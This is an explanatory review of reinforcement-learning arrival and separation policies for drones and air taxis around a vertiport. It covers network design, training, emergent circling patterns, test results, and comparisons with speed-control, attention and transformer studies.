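The reward does not penalise waiting. An aircraft without the signal can circle for ten minutes without penalty as long as it keeps its distance, so how long it waits depends on the signal rule and the traffic. Once the signal is on, flying from 700 to 200 metres earns 50 points before weighting and discounting, whatever route the aircraft takes. The main incentive to hurry is the discount factor of 0.99, which also keeps the policy's planning horizon short, since a reward five minutes away counts for only about 5% of its value.

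### A network for any number of neighbours

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of neighbours changes whenever an aircraft enters or lands. According to Waltz and Okhrin, some earlier ship researchers handled this by using only the most dangerous neighbour, while others trained a separate network for each possible number of ships. Neither method suits an airspace that may hold three aircraft or 25.

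The solution came from robots that move among pedestrians. Everett, Chen and How (2019), in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network component that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Engineers normally use it for sequences in time, such as speech. Everett and colleagues fed it the neighbours present at a single moment, one after another. At each neighbour, the LSTM updates its stored values by the rule

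new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

For each neighbour, the network computes the factors f and i, which lie between 0 and 1. The factor f sets how much of the old summary to keep, and i sets how much of the new neighbour's information to add. The final summary has the same length regardless of the number of neighbours.

Information from early in the sequence can fade. If f were 0.9 throughout, only 8% of the first neighbour's contribution would remain after 24 more neighbours. Everett and colleagues and Waltz and colleagues therefore put the nearest neighbour last. The loop has to run at least once, so an aircraft alone in the airspace needs a placeholder neighbour. *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (Waltz, Paulig and Okhrin, 2023) used an imaginary ship that posed no risk.

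The vertiport network combines this loop over neighbours with a second LSTM that loops over time:

1. For the present second and each of the two before it, an LSTM goes through the neighbours and summarises them.
2. The network joins each summary with the aircraft's own three numbers for that second.
3. The second LSTM goes through the three results from oldest to newest.
4. A final layer turns its output into the action a, using a function (tanh) that keeps a between −1 and 1.

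Each LSTM stores 64 values, and the ordinary layers between them have 64 neurons. The river system, which uses the same design, computes one action in a few milliseconds.

Three observations span only two seconds, but they provide some information that a single observation lacks. A neighbour turning at full rate changes its heading by ten degrees in that time. The rate at which the aircraft's distance to the vertiport changes gives an indication of its own speed. Errors in measured positions partly average out. The network has no record of anything older, such as how long the aircraft has been waiting or whether a neighbour has already circled twice.

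### Training the actor and its two critics

The training algorithm, LSTM-TD3, uses one actor and two critics. The critics have the same structure as the actor but also take the action as an input. After every simulated second, the program stores what the aircraft observed, how it turned, what reward it got and what it observed next. It then draws 32 such experiences at random from its store and computes a target value for each:

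target = reward + 0.99 × the lower of the two critics' estimates for the next step

Suppose the aircraft receives a reward of 0.56 and the critics' estimates for the next step are 5 and 6. The target is 0.56 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.51. Training then moves both critics' estimates for the current step towards 5.51.

Using the lower estimate protects against overestimation. Training pushes the actor towards the turns with the highest estimated values, and some of those values are high only because of errors in the critic. With a single critic, such errors would feed into the next targets and grow. Two critics are less likely to both overestimate the same turn, so the lower estimate is less likely to be too high.

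Slowly changing copies of the networks compute the targets, so that the targets don't jump with every correction. The program also adds random noise to the next action before the critics rate it, which stops the actor from relying on a turn that looks good only at one exact angle. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, or one degree of turn, and never exceeds 2.5 degrees.

Waltz and colleagues took the settings from the river system.

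| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Experiences drawn per update | 32 |
| Learning rate, actor and critics | 0.0001 |
| Size of the experience store | 500,000 |
| Experiences stored before learning starts | 5,000 |
| Actor updates | one for every two critic updates |
| Movement of the slow copies per update | 0.1% of the gap |
| Error measure; optimiser | mean squared error; Adam |
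| Earlier observations used | 2 |

Training lasts two million steps, or 23 days of flight for the aircraft whose experience the program stores. The algorithm is publicly available in *RL Dresden Algorithm Suite* (Waltz and Paulig, 2022), a collection of reinforcement learning code. Users can add their own simulated environments to the collection, so a reader could rebuild the airspace from the formulas above.

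### Whose experience counts

An aircraft must wait safely and land when its turn comes. It spends most of its flight waiting, so a store of experience from ordinary traffic would contain few landings.

Waltz and colleagues control the mixture of waiting and landing experience used for training. In each episode, they pick one aircraft at random as the main aircraft and store only its experience. Every aircraft's entrance signal is off for the first 200 seconds. Then the main aircraft alone gets the signal and has up to 50 seconds to reach the landing zone. Landing makes up 20% of the episode if the aircraft uses all 50 seconds, and 13% if it needs only 30.

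If the program had stored the experience of all 25 aircraft, each episode would have produced 6,250 seconds of data, only 50 of them (0.8%) from landing. The network could then have become good at waiting while learning little about landing.

At 13 metres per second, an aircraft covers 650 metres within the 50-second time limit, just enough to reach the landing zone from the outer edge of the airspace if it is already heading towards it.

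Training does not use the nearest-first rule. The main aircraft gets the signal wherever it is, even if others are between it and the pad. It therefore practises landing from difficult positions, which should also make it easier to use another landing order later.

### From three aircraft to 25

The other aircraft in an episode run the same network as the main one. The number of aircraft grows in stages, a method called curriculum learning. An episode has 3 to 8 aircraft during the first million steps, 8 to 15 during the next half million, and 15 to 25 during the last. To vary the situations further, training starts aircraft anywhere around the edge, not just at the gates, and points them 20 to 45 degrees left or right of the centre.

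Waltz and colleagues trained ten networks this way, each from a different random start. The average total reward rose throughout and levelled off after about 1.5 million steps. They also tried training with 25 aircraft from the first step, but this made no meaningful progress.

They attribute the failure to the complexity of the early episodes. In a rough calculation with 25 aircraft starting at independent random points on the 800-metre circle, each has a 62% chance of starting within 100 metres of another. With five aircraft, the chance is 15%. The penalty is the same at every distance within 100 metres, so turning away earns nothing until the aircraft is clear, and in dense traffic it may by then be too close to another. An untrained network surrounded by aircraft turning at random therefore gets a bad result almost whatever it does. With only a few aircraft in the same space, a good turn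 noticeably improves the reward.

Everett and colleagues also trained in stages, first with two to four agents and then with two to ten. Their second stage still included light traffic, whereas the vertiport curriculum drops it as training progresses. The vertiport system's experience store holds the latest 500,000 steps, the same length as the final stage, so by the end of training it contains only episodes with 15 or more aircraft. Any ability to handle nearly empty airspace must therefore persist from earlier stages.

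The other agents present during training also differ. Everett and colleagues included some that stood still or made no attempt to avoid others, and the river system gave each neighbouring ship a 20% chance of taking no avoiding action. In the vertiport training, the same network controlled every aircraft.

### From random turns to a roundabout

Waltz and colleagues saved the network at four points in training and ran each version with 30 aircraft entering one after another.

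Before training, the aircraft turned at random, with a slight tendency to the right. After 100,000 steps, they flew in small holding patterns near their entry gates. Holding there keeps an aircraft inside the airspace and out of the landing zone, so it avoids two of the penalties. But new arrivals came through the same gates, and incidents were frequent. After 500,000 steps, the traffic was closer to the final pattern, though aircraft still bunched together and some entered the landing zone without the signal. After two million steps, they all flew clockwise around the vertiport and turned inwards when their signal came on.

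The two intermediate versions came from the first stage of the curriculum and had never trained with more than seven other aircraft. Some of their difficulty with 30 aircraft may be due to the unfamiliar density rather than to how poorly they had learned the task.

The reward formulas explain why local holding gives way to a roundabout. At 13 metres per second, an aircraft holding in the tightest possible circle must turn at its maximum rate throughout, for a penalty of 0.29 points a second. Circling the vertiport at a radius of 500 metres requires a turn of only 1.5 degrees a second, and the penalty is about 0.002. The large circle is also 3.1 kilometres long, compared with 0.9 kilometres for the small one, which leaves far more room between aircraft. Local holding is a local optimum, a solution that small changes make worse although a much better one exists. Everett and colleagues warn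 that rewards with several competing goals tend to create local optima, but in this case training moved past local holding to the roundabout.

### How aircraft coordinate without messages

A roundabout works only if all the aircraft circle in the same direction. They have no means of agreeing on one, but each can choose its direction by observing the others' headings. Suppose 11 aircraft are spread evenly around the 500-metre circle, all flying clockwise at 13 metres per second. A twelfth that joins them in the same direction can keep a constant distance from its neighbours. If it flies the other way, it meets an oncoming aircraft every 11 seconds. Joining the flow is clearly better, and a network trained on the reward can learn to do so.

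The same effect can create the flow in the first place. Once slightly more aircraft turn right than left, turning right becomes slightly safer. Training then strengthens the tendency in all aircraft at once, because they run the same network. The slight preference for right turns before training fits this explanation, because flying clockwise means turning right. However, this evidence comes from only one run, and Waltz and colleagues do not draw that connection.

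The direction of circling varied with the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices in each training run. Some networks made the aircraft circle clockwise and others anticlockwise. Neither direction was more efficient, because the task is symmetrical. Swapping left and right turns a clockwise policy into an anticlockwise one that earns the same reward.

Training together also teaches aircraft to rely on each other's reactions. A planner that treats its neighbours' predicted paths as fixed may find every route blocked in a crowd, even though the neighbours would make room. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A policy trained among reacting aircraft has encountered this many times in training, so it can choose a path that is safe only because the others will also adjust.

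That reliance is justified only if the others follow the same convention, and separately trained fleets may not. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), robots that learned to swerve in separate training runs crash half the time when they meet. For vertiports, a mismatch becomes more likely as more companies train their own networks. With four companies, if each direction is equally likely, the chance that all four fleets circle the same way is one in eight.

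Researchers have looked for training methods that avoid arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) gives the example of a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. If both strangers choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They do better by both choosing the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that stands out. The paper's method trains agents to find such choices by making them robust to partners who choose differently among equivalent options.

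Neither direction stands out at the vertiport, so such a method would have to work without a common direction or find another way to choose one. It would also coordinate poorly with fleets that already have a convention. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents trained to avoid specialised conventions fail to coordinate with partners that use them.

Writing the direction into the reward is simpler, much as Waltz and Okhrin did with their ships. The rules of the sea require ships that meet head-on to turn right, so they deducted a point from the reward for turning left in that situation. In one test, eight ships running the same policy started evenly spaced around a circle, each heading for the opposite side. Training had included at most three other ships, which moved only in straight lines. All eight ships turned right, followed a nearly circular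 path around the centre and reached their goals without colliding. A similar penalty for circling the pad the wrong way should make separately trained fleets circle in the same direction.

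## How well did the learned arrival policy perform in tests?

Waltz and colleagues trained ten networks but tested only one, which makes aircraft circle clockwise. The other nine might perform better or worse. All but one of the tests took place in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator.

In the easiest test, 12 aircraft arrived in three waves, 30 seconds apart, with one aircraft per wave entering through each of the four gates. All flew towards the pad at 13 metres per second. No two came within 300 metres of each other, which is three times the incident distance. Equal speeds helped because no aircraft had to overtake, and the traffic was thin enough to spread out. Eleven aircraft circling the pad can stay 300 metres apart if the circle's radius is at least 532 metres, well within the airspace's 800-metre radius. With 25 aircraft, even a circle along the outer boundary would leave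 only 200 metres between neighbours.

### Up to 30 aircraft, one every 15 seconds

In the harder main study, an aircraft appeared every 15 seconds at a random gate, flying at a random speed between 10 and 16 metres per second and pointing up to 20 degrees away from the pad. Waltz and colleagues ran 30 simulations for each traffic size. They list sizes of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 30 aircraft, but their total of 180 runs implies a sixth, evidently 20.

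These sizes count all the aircraft that enter during a run. When the thirtieth aircraft enters, after 435 seconds, about five have reached the landing zone, so roughly 25 are in the air at once. That is also the largest number in training.

A long wait is more demanding when aircraft circle at different speeds, because the faster ones have to overtake the slower ones. On a circle with a 500-metre radius, an aircraft flying at 16 metres per second gains a full lap on one flying at 10 about every 520 seconds, so it has to overtake once or twice in a 1,000-second wait.

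Accidents (separation under 10 metres) happened in 8 of the 180 runs, all with 20 or more aircraft. Incidents (separation under 100 metres) were more common, but their rates stayed in single digits. Aircraft almost never entered the landing zone out of turn except in dense traffic. This exception is consistent with the reward, which penalises entering out of turn less than an incident.

Waltz and colleagues call this level of safety moderate. Accidents occurred in eight of the 180 runs (4%), but all eight were among the 90 runs with at least 20 aircraft, where the figure is 9%. Those 90 runs brought in 2,250 aircraft, so there was at least one accident for every 280 or so arrivals. No passenger service could operate at that rate, which would mean at least one accident about every seven hours at a pad landing 40 aircraft an hour.

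### Checking the gate first

Most incidents happened when an aircraft entered while another was still near the gate. An aircraft that entered 15 seconds earlier has flown only 150 to 240 metres, and the next one has a one-in-four chance of entering through the same gate. If the leader flies at 10 metres per second and the follower at 16, the gap shrinks from 150 to 100 metres in about eight seconds. The follower cannot slow down and can turn only about 40 degrees in that time. The policy controls an aircraft only after it enters, so it cannot prevent a conflict that already exists at the gate.

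Waltz and colleagues therefore repeated the study with a simple check. If any aircraft was within 300 metres of the entry gate, the newcomer used a different gate, and if all four gates were occupied, it did not enter. There were no accidents and far fewer incidents, but the study was too small to rule out an accident rate that would be unacceptable for passengers.

The check moves part of the problem outside the circle. The aircraft cannot hover, so if every gate is closed, an arriving aircraft has to keep flying beyond the boundary, near others that are also waiting. The measured waiting time starts at entry, so it excludes this delay.

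How often the gates close depends on how far from the pad the aircraft circle. An aircraft circling 500 metres from the pad never comes closer than 300 metres to a gate. But ten aircraft evenly spaced on a circle 600 metres from the pad would keep all four gates closed constantly, because each would still be within 300 metres of a gate when the next one came into range.

Waltz and colleagues reply that pre-arrival management would solve this in real operations by timing the arrivals in advance. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but it makes the accident-free result depend on both the policy and the control of inflow, and inflow control is a shared service whose failure would affect every aircraft. Some vertiport designs also cannot refuse entry. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023) assumed in *Arrival Management for High-density Vertiport and Terminal Airspace Operations* that the vertiport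 operator has no authority to hold aircraft outside the terminal airspace.

### Why the aircraft wait so long

The average time from entering the airspace to entering the landing zone rose linearly with the number of aircraft, from about 220 seconds for 5 to over 1,000 seconds for 30. A simple queue estimate comes close to both figures.

Let e be the entrance time, the number of seconds an aircraft needs to reach the landing zone after its signal comes on. The next signal comes only when the zone is free again, so aircraft reach the zone 60 + e seconds apart. They enter the airspace 15 seconds apart. If they land in order of arrival, each one spends 60 + e − 15 seconds longer in the airspace than the one before it. For N aircraft, this gives

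average time = (N − 1)/2 × (60 + e − 15) + e

In light traffic, e is probably about 45 seconds, because an aircraft flying at 13 metres per second takes 46 seconds to cover the 600 metres from a gate to the landing zone. In dense traffic, the next aircraft is usually closer. An aircraft on a 500-metre circle needs about 30 seconds to make a quarter turn inwards and fly a short straight leg.

| Aircraft | Assumed entrance time | Estimated average | Reported average |
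|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 s | 225 s | about 220 s |
| 30 | 30 s | about 1,100 s | over 1,000 s |

A different landing order would change who waits but not the average, as long as the entrance time stayed the same.

The delay therefore comes mainly from the pad and the signal rule, and better steering would reduce it only slightly. Even if every aircraft flew straight in from the 500-metre circle, which takes 23 seconds, the average for 30 aircraft would still be about 1,010 seconds. Changing the signal rule would help more. With one aircraft every 90 seconds, the pad accepts only 40 an hour, although a 60-second landing would allow 60. If the next aircraft got its signal 30 seconds before the zone became free, the average would fall to about 680 seconds.

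The average also does not show the longest waits. With 30 aircraft, the last one enters the landing zone about 44 minutes after the first one entered the airspace. Under the nearest-first rule, the first aircraft to arrive could also be the last to enter the landing zone. To establish liveness, a test would have to record the longest wait and compare it with the battery's endurance.

One arrival every 15 seconds is 240 an hour, six times what the pad can accept under this rule, so the study tests a short burst of traffic rather than sustained operation. Early services will be much quieter. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility Initial Services Assessment of eVTOL Aircraft Operations* (2026) describes simulations of piloted air taxis at Los Angeles International Airport, with controllers in the tower. The single-vertiport scenarios had about six arrivals in 45 minutes, or one every seven and a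 half minutes. At that rate, each aircraft would normally land before the next one arrived, so the policy would have no aircraft to separate.

Later demand could be much higher. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) assume a future peak of two operations (take-offs or landings) a minute at each vertiport. If half are landings, 60 aircraft would need to land each hour, and the backlog at a pad that accepts 40 an hour would grow by 20 aircraft every hour.

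### Noisy positions and clustered arrivals

Waltz and colleagues also added random errors to the observed positions, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 100 metres. They kept the gate check on and did not retrain the policy. They conclude that it is robust to noise.

If the largest error acts along the line between two aircraft, a neighbour 200 metres away appears to be within 100 metres about one time in six. The network's short memory averages out some of this error, but it could not remove a constant offset or correct deliberately falsified positions.

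Related work on drones also found that learned policies can tolerate noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (2025), Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues trained one policy with noisy positions and another without noise. The two differed little in losses of separation, and the learned approach had fewer losses than a geometric method that needs no training. But those policies resolved conflicts mostly by changing speed, which the vertiport policy cannot do.

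A further test replaced the steady inflow with clusters. All aircraft came through the south gate in four groups, 120 seconds apart, and aircraft within a group entered 10 seconds apart. Group sizes varied randomly, following a Poisson distribution with a mean of five. Waltz and colleagues published an animation of two runs, in which the aircraft quickly spread out around the pad. They conclude that the pattern of arrivals has little effect, provided that an aircraft's entry does not immediately cause an incident. Two runs are too few to measure how often this holds.

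The gate check would not have allowed these clusters. At 13 metres per second, an aircraft needs 23 seconds to get 300 metres away from the gate, but the next one was due after 10 seconds. An operator with a single arrival corridor would have to space the aircraft at least 23 seconds apart or drop the check that removed the accidents.

### No rival on the same traffic

Waltz and colleagues argue that their results strongly support using deep reinforcement learning over hand-written rules, because it handles uncertainty better and can balance several objectives. But they did not test a method without learning on the same scenarios. Their tests therefore cannot show whether the network is safer than a simple rule based on the trained policy's behaviour, in which aircraft circle clockwise at a set radius, keep a minimum distance from the aircraft ahead, and turn inwards when the signal comes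 on.

Results from other studies can't fill the gap, because the traffic and airspace differ. Chen and colleagues tested a central scheduler, also in BlueSky, with 12 aircraft on four routes. Nine of the aircraft appeared within about 100 seconds. The scheduler kept all landings more than 100 seconds apart by slowing some aircraft and sending others around a holding circle. In a test with 32 aircraft, some landings came too close together in dense traffic, because aircraft could leave the holding circle only at fixed exits. Free flight may have an advantage here, since an aircraft can turn inwards from anywhere on the circle. Only a test of both systems with the same arrivals could show how much this matters.

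Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024) note in *BlueSky-Gym* that many research groups in this field build their own simulators and scenarios, which makes their results hard to verify or compare. *BlueSky-Gym* offers a set of standard environments to use instead.

In *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026) used this software to compare a learned controller with a geometric method, a kind of comparison the vertiport study lacks. Ten drones had to merge into one line before landing. Either a trained central controller set their speeds and headings, or each drone used Modified Voltage Potential, a geometric method that makes the smallest change of velocity needed to resolve a conflict. Over 10,000 simulated episodes with a required separation of 139 metres, both methods averaged zero intrusions. The learned controller finished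 25% sooner but had slightly more outlier episodes with losses of separation.

The comparison was uneven because the learned controller could act only every 50 seconds, while the geometric method could act every 10. Vlaskin and colleagues suspect this may explain some of the outliers. Another possible reason is that the reward included efficiency as well as safety, as the vertiport reward does.

### Five drones in a room

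In the only physical test, Waltz and colleagues flew five Crazyflies, 27-gram quadcopters that can stay in the air for up to seven minutes. The airspace had a radius of 1.2 metres, and the drones flew at about 0.15 metres per second. They kept apart and entered the landing zone one by one. The researchers changed only the constants that scale the network's inputs, so that distances in the small airspace produced the same numbers as distances in the large one, and did not retrain the network.

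Cameras around the room tracked the drones. A single laptop computed every heading command, turned it into a target position and sent that position to the drone, whose onboard processor controlled the motors. Once a drone had entered the landing zone, its target was a preprogrammed position instead of one based on the policy.

This setup shows that the policy can work with real delays and imperfect tracking. It does not test onboard sensing. It also does not test the resilience that motivates decentralised control, because all five drones would have stopped receiving commands if the laptop had failed. Choi and colleagues tested a different policy on three Crazyflies, also with motion capture and one laptop, and list the lack of onboard sensing as a limitation.

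The drones also had an easier task than a winged aircraft, because a quadcopter can stop or move sideways. With the simulation's turn-rate limit of five degrees per second, a drone flying at 0.15 metres per second would have a turning radius of 1.7 metres, more than the radius of the whole airspace. To make turns proportional to those of the simulated aircraft, the drones had to change heading by up to 38 degrees per second.

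### From a camera drone to an air taxi

The simulated aircraft were also small drones, which fly much more slowly than air taxis. Choi and colleagues model an air taxi in wing-borne flight with a nominal speed of 57 metres per second and a maximum turn rate of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) per second, which they chose for passenger comfort.

| | Simulated drone | Air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Speed used here | 13 m/s | 57 m/s |
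| Maximum turn rate | 5° per second | 5.7° per second |
| Minimum turning radius | 149 m | 570 m |
| Required separation | 100 m | 457 m |
| Aircraft that fit on one circle around the pad | 31 (500 m radius) | 7 (570 m radius) |

The air taxi could circle the pad inside the 800-metre airspace only by turning as sharply as it can all the way round. On that circle, which has a radius of 570 metres, it could not turn any further inwards, so to land it would first have to swing outwards and come back. Slowing to 30 metres per second, the lowest speed in the model, would reduce the turning radius to 300 metres, but the vertiport policy cannot control speed.

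Multiplying every distance by 3.8, the ratio of the two turning radii, would restore the proportions and give an airspace radius of 3.1 kilometres and an incident distance of 380 metres. That radius is plausible for a vertiport, since Chen and colleagues' aircraft begin their arrival manoeuvres 2.8 kilometres from the pad. Changing only the scaling constants, which worked for the Crazyflies, might then work for air taxis too. Waltz and colleagues name full-size aircraft as a next step.

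Some differences would remain after rescaling. The simulated aircraft all flew at one altitude, with no wind and no equipment failures. Wind affects slow aircraft more. A headwind of 10 metres per second would reduce the ground speed of the slowest simulated drones to zero, while an air taxi would still advance at 47 metres per second.

Landing from cruise speed is harder. The air taxi in Choi and colleagues' model can slow down by at most one metre per second each second, so it needs 1.6 kilometres to stop from 57 metres per second. The enlarged landing zone would have a radius of only about 770 metres, so an aircraft would have to start slowing down in the ring where the others are still circling at full speed. The policy's training included no decelerating neighbours.

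## What do other learned separation policies show?

The vertiport policy can turn an aircraft but cannot slow it down. In most other learned separation policies, aircraft stay on fixed routes and the network changes only their speed or altitude.

### Speed control on fixed routes

In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) started this line of work by training one network to keep simulated Boeing 747s at least 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) apart. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft chose its lowest cruise speed, its highest, or its current speed. It observed its three nearest neighbours, ignoring any that had passed the crossing or were on a route that did not conflict with its own, and training converged only with these exclusions.

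The actor and the critic shared most of one network. The shared layers processed the traffic information, and separate outputs gave the probability of each speed choice (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much a policy changes in one update. For example, if a speed choice had a probability of 0.5 before the update, moving it above 0.6 or below 0.4 does not improve the training objective.

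Brittain and Wei tested 30 aircraft at a time, on three routes with two crossings and on two routes that merged. In 200 runs of the merge, every aircraft got through without a conflict. At the crossings, an average of 29.99 aircraft per run got through without a conflict, with a standard deviation of 0.141. These figures are consistent with a single conflict, between two aircraft, across all the runs.

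That is a good result for a first attempt, but the test was easy. All the aircraft were of one type, with the same starting positions and speed choices in every run. Airliners also cannot stop in mid-air, so every aircraft was bound to leave the sector eventually under any policy. Aircraft that can hover or circle might never leave.

*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) allows for the network to run either in a control centre or on board the aircraft.

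### Who goes first at a merge

Two aircraft meeting head-on can pass safely by behaving identically, but this fails at a merge, where one has to go first. If two aircraft are equally far from the merge point and both speed up, or both slow down, they still arrive together.

*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (Chen, Evans and colleagues, 2023) models this as a small game. Each aircraft loses 1 point for a conflict and 0.01 points for the extra energy used if it slows down. The game has two equally good solutions, one with each aircraft in front, and this ambiguity held back training. Chen and colleagues removed it by letting each aircraft observe only the traffic ahead of it. The follower then has to yield, and training converged much better. An exact tie would still need another rule. At the vertiport, the entrance signal settles the landing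 order before any aircraft turns in.

Deniz, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A reinforcement learning approach to vehicle coordination for structured advanced air mobility*, trained speed control for a single merge and a single crossing. They intended the policy for air taxis but simulated Airbus A318 airliners with a required separation of 2 nautical miles. Each aircraft could speed up, slow down or hold its speed every five seconds. With 20 aircraft, the policy avoided 99% of conflicts in both settings, so another system would have to resolve the remaining 1%. They give no figures for a controller without learning.

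In a comparison of two training algorithms, a PPO-based one took 96 hours to train, while DDPG took 126 hours and still had occasional accidents after it had converged. The vertiport system's algorithm is a successor to DDPG that adds a second critic, so DDPG's problems may not carry over to it.

### How attention handles any number of neighbours

Brittain and Wei's first network had room for exactly three neighbours. Later versions used an LSTM, as the vertiport network does, and then attention, which weighs all the neighbours at once. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023), in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, give the calculation. Each neighbour i first gets a score:

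scoreᵢ = sᵀ W hᵢ

Here s is the list of numbers describing the aircraft itself, hᵢ is the list describing the neighbour, and W is a grid of numbers that training adjusts. The scores then become weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all neighbours

Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The network averages their descriptions using those weights, and the result has the same length whether there are three neighbours or 30. Unlike in an LSTM, the order of the neighbours does not affect the result.

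But a weighted average doesn't preserve the number of neighbours, so two with identical descriptions produce the same average as one. Real aircraft are never in the same place, but a tight cluster in the distance could produce nearly the same average as a single aircraft.

Brittain and colleagues tested their policy on simulated air taxi traffic over New York, with 29 vertiports and existing helicopter routes stacked in five lanes between 400 and 1,600 feet. Every four seconds, an aircraft could change its speed or start moving to another lane. They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the policy divided by the probability without any separation system. They counted an NMAC when two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

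The risk ratio fell to 0.05 when at least 95% of the aircraft ran the policy, so about one in 20 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) remained. The policy performed better than an older one at every fleet size, though the older one did better when a quarter or more of the aircraft had no separation system.

But both policies used attention, so this comparison doesn't measure what attention adds. The newer one also trained on 2.36 billion simulated steps, against 256 million for the older one, which may explain much of the gain. Deniz and colleagues replaced attention with an LSTM, leaving the other layers unchanged, and the LSTM learned faster and had fewer collisions. They credit its ability to follow sequences in time, but this is doubtful because the LSTM they describe condenses information about neighbours, not a history.

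### Transformers and unfamiliar airspace

A network trained on one set of routes may fail on another. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) tried to avoid this by describing neighbouring aircraft only by their distance, direction and relative motion, with no information about routes. They trained the network on two straight routes that crossed at a random angle, then tested it on layouts not used in training. Each second, an aircraft could speed up or slow down by 5 knots, or hold its speed.

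Their network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Each neighbour becomes a token, a list of 128 numbers, and one extra token represents the aircraft itself. Every token attends to all the tokens, including itself, so the attention weights again reflect the number of neighbours. If all scores are equal, one neighbour gets half of the aircraft's attention and two neighbours together get two-thirds.

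The table gives averages per episode for the busiest traffic in each test. An NMAC is again an approach within 500 feet. The time columns give the seconds each pair of aircraft spent less than 5 nautical miles apart, summed over all pairs.

| Test | NMACs, attention only | NMACs, transformer | Seconds too close, attention only | Seconds too close, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes merging, 11 or more aircraft | 0.014 | 0.002 | 651 | 79 |
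| Merge followed by a crossing, 11 or more | 0.023 | 0.000 | 1,246 | 215 |
| Random routes, 7 or more | 0.018 | 0.009 | 3,525 | 3,626 |

These figures are for a transformer with one layer. Versions with two and three layers did worse overall, perhaps because they needed more training.

The improvement is large on merging routes. On random routes, the test closest to free flight, aircraft controlled by the transformer spent slightly longer too close together than those controlled by the older network. Aziz and Wei point out that changing speed is not very effective there. The result is therefore not evidence against free flight in which aircraft can turn.

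The NMAC counts also look better than they should, because the simulation removed some aircraft. In the random-route test, it removed any aircraft that had lost separation and could brake to a stop, so those aircraft could not have an NMAC later. In training, it also removed aircraft more than 20 minutes overdue, to represent a limited battery and to break deadlocks in which every aircraft hovers. Aziz and Wei do not report how many aircraft ran late. That number matters as much as the NMAC count for an arrival system, because an overdue air taxi is still in the air with people aboard.

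### Trading separation against noise

In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (Murthy, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the network controlled only altitude. In the simulation, 136 aircraft flew along fixed corridors between ten vertiports in South Austin, Texas, at five altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet. An aircraft passing at 1,000 feet makes about 74 decibels of noise on the ground, compared with 68 at 3,000 feet, but every extra 500 feet takes about 5% more energy for the trip.

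When noise had a small weight in the reward, aircraft climbed to reduce noise, descended to avoid a conflict, and then climbed again. Once noise made up 20% of the weight, the reward for quiet flight outweighed the penalty for conflicts. Aircraft then stayed at 3,000 feet even when conflicts persisted, and losses of separation (aircraft less than 150 metres apart) increased.

Murthy and colleagues also ran a simple rule on the same 20 traffic scenarios. At each intersection, the incoming routes took turns using an altitude, and aircraft on the other routes hovered until their turn came. The rule prevents losses of separation by design, and none occurred. The learned policy, with 5% of the weight on noise, averaged 4.3 losses per scenario. Under the rule, aircraft hovered for 93 seconds on average, and trips took 635 seconds, compared with 585 under the learned policy. Average noise differed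 by less than one decibel. For a passenger service, removing every loss of separation is well worth an extra 50 seconds per trip.

Some of the gap may come from the noise term, because policies trained for separation alone had only about one loss of separation per scenario, though that is still one more than the rule had.

Ribeiro's doctoral thesis, *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also found that learning could not yet outperform geometric methods at resolving conflicts. Those methods calculate a coordinated manoeuvre exactly, and a trained network cannot match their precision. Learning did reduce losses of separation when it was used for decisions that have no good formula, such as setting speed limits, changing altitude and assigning headings to altitude layers. This suggests a more modest role for learning, in organising the traffic while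 a fixed rule handles avoidance.

### How much safety comes from limiting traffic

Chen, Evans and colleagues combined a learned speed controller with a limit on traffic called demand-capacity balancing. This method divides time at each merge or crossing into 200-second windows and allows a fixed number of aircraft in each. A flight that would arrive in a full window waits on the ground until a later window has room.

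The study simulated three routes with one merge and one crossing. It compared the learned controller with a simple rule that slows an aircraft when the one ahead is too close and speeds it up when the gap is large. The table gives the estimated mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours under heavy demand. The target was 0.94, a US goal for general aviation.

| Separation in flight | No limit | 9 per window | 7 per window | 4 per window |
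|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 145 | 122 | 76 |
| Simple rule | 908 | 371 | 115 | 0.74 |
| Learned controller | 196 | 24 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Without a limit, the learned controller removed only about 5% of the estimated collisions. A limit of seven without a controller removed about 40%. Together they removed 99.7%, so it makes little sense to credit either alone. In heavy traffic, the simple rule did more harm than good because aircraft slowed to their minimum speed and blocked those behind.

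The learned controller met the target with up to seven aircraft per window, compared with four for the rule. Under heavy demand, this higher limit cut the average wait on the ground from 505 seconds to 158. The margin was thin, though, as going from seven aircraft to nine raised the estimate 36-fold.

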